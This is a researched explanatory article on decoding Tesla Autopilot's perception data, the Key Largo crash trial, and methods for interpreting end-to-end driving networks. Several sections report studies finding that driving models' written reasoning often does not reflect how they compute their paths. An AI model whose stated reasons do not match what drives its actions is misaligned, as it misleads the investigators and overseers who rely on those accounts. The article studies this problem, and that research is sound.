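Most people see only the clips that companies pick. For Tesla, there is an unusual outside record, mostly from one researcher known online as greentheonly, verygreen or Green. *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) describes him as a supercomputing specialist in Nashville who has studied Tesla's computers since 2017 and reports flaws to the company. His published overlays date from 2018 to 2020, and Tesla has since replaced much of the software.

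The earliest examples combined still pictures and short videos with the car's records. Electrek's *A rare look at what Tesla Autopilot can see and interpret* published them with his explanation. A collaborator called DamianXVI had drawn the radar's detections as circles, with colours for moving, stopped, stationary and unknown objects. Bigger circles meant closer objects, and a thick outline marked one that Autopilot was probably tracking. Some circles appeared in empty space because the radar was poor at measuring height. When it gave no height, the program drew the circle at height zero.

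A second set, from March 2018, came with the list of objects that Autopilot was tracking, including each object's dimensions, relative speed, the confidence that it existed and the probability that it was an obstacle. One picture showed a stopped work truck with a box around it and an obstacle probability of 25 percent. A worker in the picture had no such rating. Green took this as proof that Autopilot did detect stopped vehicles, which some people had doubted, but he added that it might still ignore them. In any overlay of this kind, a box shows that an object was on the list, but the software may still have rated it as probably harmless. Green also warned that the pictures left out the detected lanes and anything that came from maps.

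### The Paris drive

Later in 2018 the same two people published long videos from a Tesla that a human drove around Paris, with the drawings laid over footage from the main front camera. They explained what each mark meant, as far as they knew, in a forum post titled *Seeing the world in autopilot, part deux*.

| Drawn on the video | What the makers knew or guessed |
|---|---|
| Green area on the road | space the car could drive in |
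| Coloured lines | lane and road boundaries of several types; they did not know which colour meant what |
| Boxes around objects | type, 3D position and distance recovered; the boxes were flat because they had not found enough data for 3D ones |
| Percentage after the type | a guess: confidence that the object was what the label said |
| Moving or stopped | taken from the radar |
| Distance and relative speed | taken from the cameras, since both seemed accurate even without a radar return, though distances were sometimes wrong |
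| Orange ribbon | a guess: the path Autopilot planned, fitted to the image as well as they could |

The post mentions no independent measurement of distance, so "accurate" probably means the numbers looked plausible beside the video. Distance is the hardest thing for a viewer to judge from an overlay.

Many errors were still visible. The software labelled a container as a vehicle and a poster as a pedestrian, and it completely missed a pedestrian in a reddish jacket, though one case can't show whether the colour mattered. It also mistook a piece of construction equipment for a truck, an error that would probably do no harm. When another car nearly hit the Tesla from the left, Autopilot gave no warning.

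The overlay also had errors in its lanes. Twice it showed a turn lane where the road had no markings for one. Elsewhere it correctly showed turn lanes before their markings came into view. The software was evidently inferring lanes from the layout of the street, and the overlay did not show which lanes were inferred. On a motorway, the green area also covered a gore like the one the Tesla in Mountain View had steered into a few months earlier. It correctly excluded a gore with bollards around it.

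Traffic cones had no box colour of their own, but they changed the shape of the green area, as a fallen load might. The post's list of highlights includes no debris, so the drive gives little evidence of how well this worked for debris.

A forum member asked whether the flickering boxes were a fault in the drawing and was told that they came from the system itself. An object that vanished and came back had a new identity number, which meant the software had lost track of it and started again. The occasional torn picture, however, came from the video capture.

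They repeated that these were not the pictures Tesla's own engineers used, that they did not understand all the values, and that they did not know what Tesla's tools looked like. That version contained code for reading traffic signals and for local maps, but it seemed to be switched off. The side cameras apparently only measured light.

They also made a version without the camera images. The perception network takes the video as input, but the later parts of the software have only the drawn quantities. Electrek argued that the stripped version was closer to what Autopilot works with because the software can't interpret the background video, which is right only for those later parts. The overlay hides this limit because a viewer who sees the person in the red jacket in the normal video unconsciously fills in the missing detection. In the stripped version, the viewer sees an empty street. A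 viewer can't spot a miss from that version alone, so it is most useful next to the original.

### Tesla's own overlay

In December 2020 Green published video from Augmented Vision, a developer mode in Tesla's software that he had used to record more than five minutes of driving. Electrek described the mode as the live feed from the Autopilot cameras with the detections and the planned path drawn on top. Tesla's engineers had written the drawing code this time, so nobody had to guess what each number meant. But they had also chosen what to draw, so the mode showed only what they had found useful.

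The software's outputs went beyond boxes. *Tesla Full Self-Driving Code Contains Secret "Augmented Reality View"* (Tangermann, 2020) quotes a post in which Green praised the detection of a stop line and complained that the software gave only a 31 percent probability that the car was indoors. He also noticed that the two halves of the car's computer were processing images at different rates, both far from the nominal 36 frames per second. This matters for replay because a desk computer can process every frame, however long it takes, and may find objects that the car missed with fewer frames to work from.

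Green asked why Tesla didn't offer the mode to customers. Electrek guessed that the company did not want drivers to watch the centre screen. Tesla had said that most accidents on Autopilot involved overconfident drivers, and a video full of well-placed boxes would probably make some drivers more overconfident.

### What the data from Key Largo showed

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. The two-lane road ends at a T-junction. Autopilot would have limited the car to 72 km/h there, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 100 km/h. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

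The estate and Angulo sued Tesla. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts that neither side materially disputed. The car had detected a stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, the end of the drivable space, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash. It showed a visual alert, and no cause was recorded. At 100 km/h a car travels about 46 metres in that time, and it needs about 55 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Full braking at that instant would have cut the impact speed to roughly 40 km/h, but a driver needs most of 1.65 seconds to react.

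The jury saw a video that drew the recovered data over the camera footage. By Kushner's account, it showed the outer boundary of drivable space as a blue line, the stop sign, the blinking red light and the Tahoe, and the projected path as a yellow line that swung wildly and at one point ran straight into the Tahoe. He writes that it also gave a glimpse of both people. TechSpot's *Hacker's intervention exposes Tesla crash records, shifts legal precedent* also reports that the data showed the system registering "the pedestrians", but the court's list has only one. Viewers of an overlay can easily confuse a person the camera recorded with a person the software detected, and only a box or a log entry shows that the software detected someone.

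The car's description of the road included no obstacle in the Mountain View crash, but it did include one in the Key Largo crash, where neither the forward collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated.

### How the two sides read it

According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs argued that the data and video proved Autopilot had detected the Tahoe and then failed to warn the driver. Tesla said that McGee alone was to blame and that no car available in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also argued that his foot on the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking, which the plaintiffs disputed. Nobody disputed that he had pressed the pedal less than 20 percent of the way down, or that Autopilot stays on at that level.

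Testimony from Tesla's representative, Eloy Rubio Blanco, explains much of the gap between what the system detected and what it did. According to the transcript highlights in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025), he accepted that in 2019 the emergency braking would not activate in a collision at a T-junction, so by his account it worked as Tesla had designed it. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA who testified for the plaintiffs, responded that Tesla had never told owners about this limit. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' other main expert, had not given a firm opinion that the braking should have activated.

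The overlay is strong evidence against any claim that the cameras missed the Tahoe, but it can't settle whether the car could have stopped. For that, one also needs to know when the Tahoe first appeared in the data, and with what confidence. If the software takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 69 metres to stop, a distance it covers in two and a half seconds at its original speed. A detection in the last two seconds would therefore have come too late to avoid the crash, though braking would still have made it less severe. McGee had a clear view of the junction for at least 300 metres, which gave him about 11 seconds.

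Kushner's suggestion that the failure came from Tesla's decision to rely on cameras alone doesn't fit this car well. Tesla only began to drop radar in 2021, and the software had detected the Tahoe anyway.

### Who had the data

For years the plaintiffs had no such video. According to Kushner, a Tesla technician told the police investigator in 2019 that the file on the car's Autopilot computer was corrupted, and Tesla's lawyers later wrote that the company could not produce an "augmented" clip. In 2024 Green recovered the data for the plaintiffs from the original computer, with Tesla's representatives present. He found log entries showing that the car had sent the data to Tesla and that Tesla had received it.

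David Shoemaker, Tesla's Autopilot manager, testified that the most plausible explanation for the missing data was that someone at the company had deleted it, most likely as part of a large batch of files. Tesla has denied hiding anything on purpose and says it could not find the data. Either way, for more than five years only Tesla, the defendant, was able to draw the picture. An overlay of a crash can be made only if the carmaker hands over the data or someone else decodes it.

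### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found that Tesla had sold the car with a defect that was a legal cause of the harm. It assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and 67 percent to McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the damages against Tesla as $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

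The verdict concerned two design defects rather than a failure of the perception software. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* summarises the defects that the judge had allowed the jury to consider. Drivers could switch Autopilot on where it was not designed to work, such as Card Sound Road, and it did too little to make sure they were paying attention. McGee had been locked out of Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three months, and each time he could get it back by putting the car in park and then in drive again. Both defects would have existed whatever the car detected. The video probably still mattered to the jurors, who watched it frame by frame, but the legal theory did not depend on it.

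Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing in part that the evidence about the missing data should never have reached the jury. She refused in February 2026. The case is now before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, filed jointly with other business groups, supports Tesla. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs answered in September 2026 that the jury had heard enough evidence. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported on 9 November that Tesla was again urging the court to throw out the verdict, so the appeal was still open then.

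### The Wall Street Journal's reconstructions

In 2024 the Wall Street Journal re-enacted 222 Tesla crashes, according to Notebookcheck. Its reporters paired raw Autopilot data with footage from the cars' cameras and matched state crash reports with NHTSA's federal database. In 44 of the crashes, about one in five, the car had veered suddenly while on Autopilot.

That count describes what the cars did. A reporter can confirm from video or a police report that a car swerved suddenly, but needs the system's recovered outputs to find out whether a false lane line caused the swerve. Calculating a crash rate from the 222 crashes would also require the distance driven.

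The method can be more informative for single crashes. The Journal covered the May 2021 crash that killed Steven Hendrickson, whose Model 3 hit an overturned double trailer while on Autopilot. The video alone shows a car driving into a trailer. With the software's outputs drawn on top, an investigator can tell whether the software failed to detect the trailer or detected it and drove on, as happened at Key Largo.

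## Networks that drive without an explicit picture, and maps of what they looked at

An overlay of the Key Largo crash could help a jury because Autopilot's software kept a list of objects and boundaries that someone could decode and draw. An end-to-end network can output a driving path without producing such a list. Its only intermediate results are features, thousands of unlabeled numbers, so engineers and investigators need other ways to find out which parts of the street affected the path.

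### One network in place of three modules

In the classic chain of modules, the planner receives a list from perception and has no access to anything the list omits. The cyclist's row, for example, has no column for a glance over the shoulder, which often comes just before a cyclist moves out. Engineers could add one, but they would have to think of it first and then label thousands of examples. They also usually train each module separately, so if perception tends to report cyclists late, training the planner can't correct that.

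Developers train an end-to-end network to match the path a human driver took. Training uses gradients to adjust every layer, including the layers that process the images. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one number feeding into it changes slightly. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs AI at Tesla, said the gradients flow from the car's controls back to its sensor inputs, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. One of his examples was whether to drive around a puddle or briefly use an empty oncoming lane, a judgement that is hard to write down as a rule.

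Faults are harder to find in a network that drives without an explicit picture. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Elluswamy as saying that Tesla used to prefer modules because they were "so much easier to debug". Training also rewards any cue that predicts what human drivers did, even one that has little to do with why they did it.

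### Three developers' versions

Tesla goes furthest towards a single network. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), one end-to-end visualisation, which needs less computation, has replaced "all of the explicit model signals". This could mean that the network no longer outputs boxes and lanes, or only that the screen no longer uses them.

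Waymo also trains its network end to end, but keeps an explicit description of the scene. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network with three parts. The first merges camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and outputs both unlabelled features and a list of objects. The second is a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs text, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini. It handles rare situations. For example, if a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, the model can signal that the car should turn around, even though the lanes beside the fire may be free. The third part uses the results of the other two to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's path.

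A separate layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer non-negotiable for driverless service. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes a Waymo executive as saying that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo's post gives no test results for such systems, and the company competes with Tesla, so the executive's claim is an informed opinion from an interested party.

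Nvidia's open model Alpamayo writes a reason before it outputs a path. The paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) calls this reason a "Chain of Causation". A vision-language model takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes a sentence, for example about slowing down for a speed bump. A second network then refines random numbers in several steps into accelerations and curvatures, which give the path.

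### Boxes decoded on the side

An end-to-end network can still output boxes, lanes or an occupancy grid. Developers attach extra layers to the features that the path is computed from, and train those layers on labelled objects. These are side outputs, because the path doesn't pass through them:

- camera images → shared features → path layers → driving path
- camera images → shared features → box layers → boxes on a screen

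Suppose the shared features include a number a, which is high when there is a bicycle shape in the image, and a number b, which is high when the car ahead has its brake lights on. The box layers use a as the confidence score for a cyclist, with a threshold of 0.5. In the training recordings, the car ahead almost always braked for the same cyclists as the human driver did, so the path layers have learned to set the speed from the brake lights alone:

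speed in km/h = 50 − 20 · b.

| Scene | a | b | Box for the cyclist | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist in full view, no car ahead | 0.9 | 0 | yes | 50 km/h |
| Cyclist mostly hidden by a braking car ahead | 0.3 | 1 | no | 30 km/h |

With no car ahead, the box is correct but the path ignores the cyclist. When the self-driving car is behind the braking car, it slows down even though the box is missing. A real network has far more features, and nobody knows in advance what each one responds to, so an engineer can't work this out from the weights.

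Side outputs are still useful. If developers train the box layers together with the path, the shared features have to include where objects are, and the path layers may learn to use that information. Developers can also add box layers to a finished network without changing the rest of it. If the boxes are accurate, the features must contain the objects' positions, but the path layers might not use those positions.

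Waymo says the explicit objects it displays also let the car validate paths while driving, so a path that runs through a cyclist's box can be rejected even if the network that generated it ignored the cyclist. An object missing from the list can't trigger a rejection, though. Waymo calls the validation layer independent but doesn't describe in detail what data it uses, so it is unclear how often one perception error would affect both the path and the check.

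### Gradient maps, step by step

An attribution map estimates how much each pixel influenced an output. A planned path consists of many numbers, so an engineer first has to choose one to explain, such as the car's sideways position three seconds ahead. The map for that number might highlight the kerb, while the map for the car's speed might highlight a van.

The simplest kind is a gradient map:

1. Run the images through the network and record the chosen output, S.
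2. Work backwards from S, layer by layer, calculating how much a small change in each number would change S, until the calculation reaches the pixels.
3. Colour each pixel by the size of its effect, ∂S/∂x, where x is the pixel's brightness.

If a network took only two pixels as input and calculated S = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradient map would show 3 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second. But a gradient only describes the effect of small changes. Suppose the braking output rises with a pixel's value x until the output reaches 1, which is full braking, and then stays there. At x = 2 the car is braking fully because of this pixel, but changing x slightly would not affect the braking, so the gradient is 0 and the pixel looks irrelevant.

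Integrated gradients, a later method, avoids this by starting from a baseline image, often a black one, and adding up the gradients while the baseline gradually turns into the real image:

attribution = (x − x₀) · (average gradient between x₀ and x),

where x₀ is the pixel's value in the baseline. In the braking example x₀ is 0, and the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second. The attribution is therefore 2 · 0.5 = 1, which is the whole braking output. But with a black baseline, x − x₀ is zero for every black pixel, so a black tyre gets no attribution even if the network depends on it.

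### Attention maps

Many current networks are transformers, which divide each image into small patches and calculate how much weight to give each one. This provides a map almost for free:

1. For each point on the path, the network compares a set of numbers describing that point with a set describing each patch.
2. It turns the results into weights that add up to 1.
3. It averages the patches' features using these weights and passes the average on to the next layer.
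4. An engineer draws the weights over the image as a heat map.

A patch of sky can have an attention weight of 0.6 and still contribute almost nothing, if its features are close to zero or later layers discard them. By the later layers, each patch's features also contain information from other patches, so the bright spot on the map may not be where the information came from. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, warn that attention may not match the evidence a driving network uses.

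### Nvidia's shifting test

The classic study of such maps in a car is *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017). It investigates what PilotNet, an early end-to-end network from Nvidia, relied on to steer. PilotNet took single images from one front camera and output only a steering command, the inverse of the turning radius.

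PilotNet had five layers that extracted features from the image, followed by three that turned them into a steering command. To map what the network looked at without using gradients, the researchers averaged the activity at each position in each of the five layers. They then enlarged the average from the topmost layer to the size of the one below, multiplied the two, and repeated this down to the image. The maps highlighted lane lines and the bottom edges of cars, but mostly left out the line of a pedestrian crossing. On a street without lane markings, they highlighted the parked cars, and on another road the grass at the edge.

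These maps look sensible, but the method never passes through the three steering layers. Filling those layers with random numbers would make the steering useless but leave the map unchanged. A separate experiment was therefore needed to test whether the highlighted pixels affect the steering. The researchers widened the highlighted region by 30 pixels and shifted it sideways while the rest of the image stayed in place. Then they shifted only the rest, and finally the whole image, and recorded the median change in steering across 200 images.

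Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, and the change grew in proportion to the shift. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that PilotNet steered mainly by something in the highlighted regions. The test doesn't show which object mattered, because everything highlighted moved together, along with a wide margin around it. The shifted images were also unnatural, with a strip of road cut out and pasted a few pixels away.

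### Maps that survived scrambling

A year later Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether common kinds of map depend on what a network has learned. They used image classifiers, which name the object in a photograph. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the image, and redrew the map after each step. A scrambled network can't recognise anything, so its map should look different from the original.

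When researchers scrambled parts of the network, plain gradient maps changed. So did maps from GradCAM, which colours regions by their effect through the last feature-extracting layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back to the pixels, hardly changed however much of the network they scrambled. Neither did maps that combined guided backpropagation with GradCAM. The maps from these last two methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines and involves no learning.

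With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. The signs of the values, which show whether a pixel raises or lowers the output, lost their connection to the original map almost immediately, but a heat map that shows only strength hides this. The outline survives because the formula multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline image, and when the baseline is black, that difference is the photograph itself.

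In another experiment they trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as a viewer would expect if the network could read it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome depends on the task. In images with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Almost any method will highlight a single bird on a plain background. A street scene contains dozens of objects, so a map that picks out one of them is stronger evidence of what the network used. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

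### Several cameras and a whole path

Newer work applies these methods to networks with cameras all around the car. *TuringPAI* (2026) used integrated gradients to trace a planned path back to parts of seven camera views, and compared the maps from two versions of the network that processes the images. In the examples, both versions' maps highlighted broadly similar objects, but the newer version's were usually more concentrated around key objects, with less on sky and buildings. In one view, the newer version's map also highlighted a pedestrian or cyclist at the front left that was less apparent in the other's. The paper describes the difference as qualitative and varying between views. The crisp shapes in the maps come partly from the photographs, given what Adebayo and colleagues found about this method. Repeating the comparison with scrambled weights would show how much.

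Yang and colleagues avoided gradients altogether. They divided the images from six cameras into small regions and searched for the ones the path depended on, using two criteria. If the network receives only the chosen regions, the path should stay close to the original. If it receives everything except those regions, the path should change a lot. In symbols, with y as the original path, y(S) as the path from the chosen regions S alone and y(rest) as the path from everything else, the search looks for regions that make

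λ₁ · (−‖y(S) − y‖) + λ₂ · ‖y(rest) − y‖

as large as possible. The bars stand for the distance between two paths, and the λs set how much each criterion counts. Trying every combination would take far too long, so the search ranks large groups of regions first and then the smaller regions inside each group.

The researchers then asked whether they could spot a bad path from the shape of the map. They measured how concentrated the map was over all six images and within each image, and how unevenly it was spread across the cameras. They expected a path that depends on one small patch of one image to be fragile. They tested three published driving networks on recorded nuScenes scenes and counted a collision whenever the planned path ran through the labelled box of another object.

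The three measures together gave an AUROC of 0.77. Given one path that led to a collision and one that didn't, they would rate the colliding path as riskier 77 times out of 100, compared with 50 for guessing. The number and arrangement of objects in the scene gave only 0.55 to 0.64, so the maps contain information beyond how busy the street was. The measures would still make a poor alarm, because at this AUROC a threshold that catches 70 percent of the colliding paths would typically also flag about 30 percent of the safe ones. If one path in a hundred led to a collision, there would be about 40 false alarms for each correct one.

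Heat maps also tend to highlight only the most prominent influence on an output, as *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) points out, but a driving decision usually has several. The cyclist, the narrow gap and the green light all affect the car's speed beside the van. A map that highlights the cyclist doesn't show whether the network is responding to the bicycle, its distance from the kerb, or the edge of the van next to it.

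### Reasons in words

A written explanation can name a cause, which a heat map can't. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) promotes Alpamayo partly for this reason, claiming that its explanations enable transparency and safety auditing. Waymo's network can produce text too. A slide in Tsui (2026), *ML at Waymo*, lists "rationales" among the outputs of the company's vision-language model.

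The sentence may have little effect on the path, however, even though it comes first. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the network that generates Alpamayo's path can use everything the language model has stored, including the images, the car's recent motion and the sentence. The network can calculate a path from the images and motion alone, in which case the sentence agrees with the path without having influenced it.

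Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested this by training driving models with different pieces missing. They built about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a dataset of real driving, and gave GPT-4.1 the correct positions of objects and the human driver's path so it could write the reasoning. They tested each model on 2,800 scenarios, once against the recorded path and once in a simulation where the car followed the model's plan and the other traffic followed the recording. The table gives the models' scores out of 100 for a three-second path.

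| What the model had | Recorded path | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Images, written reasoning, own motion and route | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images, own motion and route | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Own motion and route only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and written reasoning only | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| Everything, but with a conflicting decision swapped into the reasoning | 92.4 | 92.2 |

A model that received no images scored as well as one that received every input. Most cars keep moving in roughly the same way over three seconds, so a model can score well by continuing the car's recent motion. This is a problem with the test as much as with the models, because if a model can score well without seeing the road, a good score doesn't show that reasoning helps. When the researchers swapped left and right in the car's recent sideways motion, every output they inspected from one model contradicted itself. For example,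 the text gave correct reasons for a left turn, but the path went right.

These were research models, and Alpamayo may behave differently. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites an experiment by Priyadershi and Frtunikj that disturbed the sensor inputs of Alpamayo-R1. The model's path deviated 5.3 times more when its written reasoning changed than when it didn't. A change in the text is therefore a useful warning sign, but the experiment doesn't show that the text caused the change in the path, because a disturbance that hides a pedestrian could easily change both.

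*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 13 models answered questions about causes with how well they drove. The questions separate objects that affect the car now, such as a green light, from objects that could soon affect it, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, and from objects that don't matter, such as a parked car on the far side. The best model answered 70.6 percent correctly, compared with 45.8 percent for guessing. Across the models, accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to the error in the path (a correlation of −0.1). Alpamayo-1.5 answered only 36.9 percent correctly but had one of the smaller path errors. Its score may be low partly because the researchers counted any answer their program couldn't read as wrong.

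They also replaced the reasoning in one scene with texts that called for incompatible manoeuvres, and Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change. A single scene is not enough to tell how often this happens.

### Training the words to match

Developers can reward a model when its path matches its stated reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* describes this kind of training, and *WorkDrive* (2026), a project on driving through roadworks, explains why it is needed. Training on examples teaches a model to write plausible reasons, but doesn't force the path to match them. WorkDrive therefore compares the model's stated manoeuvre with the direction in which its path bends, and rewards agreement. After this training, the two agreed in every test.

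A network's written reasoning can match its path every time without affecting it. For example, the network might compute both "nudge left" and a leftward path from the same images, in which case deleting the sentence would not change the path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model arrives at its path. For the study, an annotator compared 200 pairs of Alpamayo outputs from before and after an additional round of training. The path often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

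They then trained a second network, the critic, to score whether each step of the reasoning fits the scene and the previous step, and used the scores as a reward. On artificially altered scenes with rare hazards, the resulting model responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading existing model. They acknowledge that a model could pass all the critic's checks and still calculate its path in some way other than its reasoning describes.

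### Changing the scene to see if the path changes

A tester has to change one thing, keep everything else the same, and compare the paths to establish that a network uses that thing. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the written reasoning of four driving models, including two versions of Alpamayo, and removed objects from the images given to three of the four.

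For the words, they edited the model's own reasoning and generated the path again from the same images. One edit reversed the decision, so that "stop for the pedestrian" became a claim that the way was clear. Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so they also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of the meaning = path change after the edit − path change after the paraphrase.

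The sentence's meaning had a small effect in all the models compared with blanking the cameras. Blanking every camera is a drastic change, so almost any edit to one sentence would look small beside it. It may also be good if a car doesn't drive on just because a sentence wrongly claims the crossing is empty. But in that case an investigator can't treat the sentence as the reason for the path.

For the images, they removed the object cited as important in the model's reasoning. Software marked the object in every frame from every camera that had recorded it, people corrected the marks, and an image-generating network filled the gap with plausible background. They chose a tool that also removes shadows and reflections, and discarded scenes where a trace remained, such as the red glow of a deleted car's tail lights. Such traces can affect what a network detects. Van Dijk and de Croon's network,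 for example, detected a fridge only once it had a shadow. The edited set covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

The model then wrote new reasoning and generated a new path. If the cyclist disappears and the car no longer plans to slow down, the network was using something about the cyclist. If the text stops mentioning the cyclist but the car still plans to slow down, the text reflects the scene and the path depends on something else. If the path changes while the text still mentions a cyclist, the text is not a reliable record of what the cameras showed. Manalu and colleagues concluded from both experiments that the models' reasoning is only weakly connected to their driving.

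An unchanged path is harder to interpret than a changed one. If there is a red light behind the cyclist, the car will stop with or without the cyclist, and the tester has to remove both to find out whether either matters alone. The car's motion history can also hide an effect. Manalu and colleagues kept it the same in the edited scenes, so if the car had already begun to brake for the cyclist, that braking was still in its input. Song and colleagues' results suggest that some models would continue it. Models like Alpamayo also start from random numbers, so a tester needs to use the same numbers for both runs or measure how much the path varies when the scene stays the same.

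A tester can often learn more by moving an object than by deleting it. If the cyclist moves out from the kerb in steps of 25 centimetres, a network that uses the cyclist's position should at some point slow the car or leave more room, and the tester can find the position where it does. Bojarski and colleagues' test had this advantage because the steering changed in proportion to the shift.

All of these experiments need access to the network, which outsiders don't have for cars on sale. Without the carmaker's help, they can still run a cruder version on a test track by driving a car past a parked van ten times with a dummy cyclist beside it and ten times without the cyclist. This covers very few scenes and can't show whether the car reacted to the bicycle or to its shadow.

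## What the driver's screen shows

Engineers can delete a cyclist from a network's input and check whether the planned path changes, but the driver has only the display. For about ten years, carmakers have mostly drawn this display from the list of detected objects. In November 2026, Tesla began replacing its version with video from a generative network, which changed what an owner can conclude from the screen.

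### How the usual display is made

In the standard arrangement, the driving software outputs boxes, object classes and lane lines, according to 钛媒体's *四大工程秘密*, an article on a Chinese technology site. The chip that runs the car's screens then feeds this output into a 3D video game engine, which assembles a scene from ready-made models. Tesla used an engine called Godot, and other makers often use Unity or Unreal Engine.

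For the cyclist beside the van, the steps are roughly these:

1. The software drops every object whose confidence score is below the display's threshold, along with any kinds of object that the carmaker has chosen not to draw.
2. It smooths the position of each remaining object over several frames so that the drawing doesn't jitter.
3. It looks up the object's class in a fixed list of models and finds a bicycle with a rider.
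4. It places the model on a drawn road at the listed position and heading, and renders the scene from a virtual camera above and behind the car.

Carmakers don't publish their smoothing settings, but a simple version shows the trade-off. Suppose that ten times a second the software calculates

shown position = 0.3 · new position + 0.7 · previously shown position.

Smoothing the cyclist's position over successive frames reduces a typical jitter of 1 metre to about 0.4 metres if the errors in those frames are independent, but it also delays the drawing. A car at 50 km/h approaches the cyclist at about 9 metres a second, or 0.9 metres per update at ten updates a second, so the cyclist is drawn about 2 metres further away than detected. The software can correct for this using the cyclist's estimated speed, but then an error in the speed also misplaces the drawing.

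Designers face a similar choice when the software loses an object for a few frames. The display can remove the figure at once, which produces flicker, or keep drawing it for a while. In the Paris overlays from 2018, the boxes flickered because Autopilot itself kept losing objects. A display that held each figure for a second would look steadier, but it would hide that fault and keep showing a pedestrian the software no longer tracks.

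### What the drawing hides and what it invents

A bicycle with a score of 0.51 looks the same on the screen as one with a score of 0.98. Position errors are also hard to see. Suppose the virtual camera is 5 metres above the road and 10 metres behind the car, points level and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The ground formula then puts a vehicle 100 metres ahead of the car about 45 rows below the horizon on the screen. If the software places the vehicle 6 metres too far away, the drawing moves up by about two rows. The stock model's shape and texture don't reveal the error either, because they are the same wherever the software puts the model.

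When a real object is missing from the screen, the driver can't tell why. The software may not have detected it, may have given it a score too low to be displayed, or may have no model for it. In the last two cases, the planner may still be reacting to the object. For example, a fallen load can fill cells in an occupancy grid and stop the car without appearing among the drawn vehicles.

The display can also show an object outside the list as something on it. Tesla owners have filmed their cars at level crossings drawing a passing train as a row of lorries. A classifier with no class for trains has to divide its score among the classes it has, so a goods wagon might get 0.6 for "lorry", 0.3 for "bus" and 0.1 for "car". The gaps between wagons look much like the gaps between queuing lorries, so the train appears as several lorries. The mistake doesn't affect the decision to wait, since the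 way is blocked in either case. It could matter for prediction, because a lorry can stop quickly or turn off and a train can't.

A correct detection can also produce a false scene. In 2021 a driver filmed a Tesla following a lorry that carried dismantled traffic lights. The screen showed a stream of traffic lights flying towards the car. The lights were real, but the software treated each one as if it were fixed beside the road. A driver can easily spot an error this strange, but a missing pedestrian on an otherwise tidy screen is much harder to notice and more dangerous.

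### Reality View

On 21 November 2026 Tesla released version 15 of FSD to members of its early access programme. The release notes published by Teslarati describe the new display under two names. The entry for Tesla Augmented Reality is about replacing "all of the explicit model signals". The entry for Tesla Reality View describes a "real-time generative driving visualization" that streams a view from a virtual camera above the car. The driver can fill the screen with this view, split the screen between it and the map, or show only the map.

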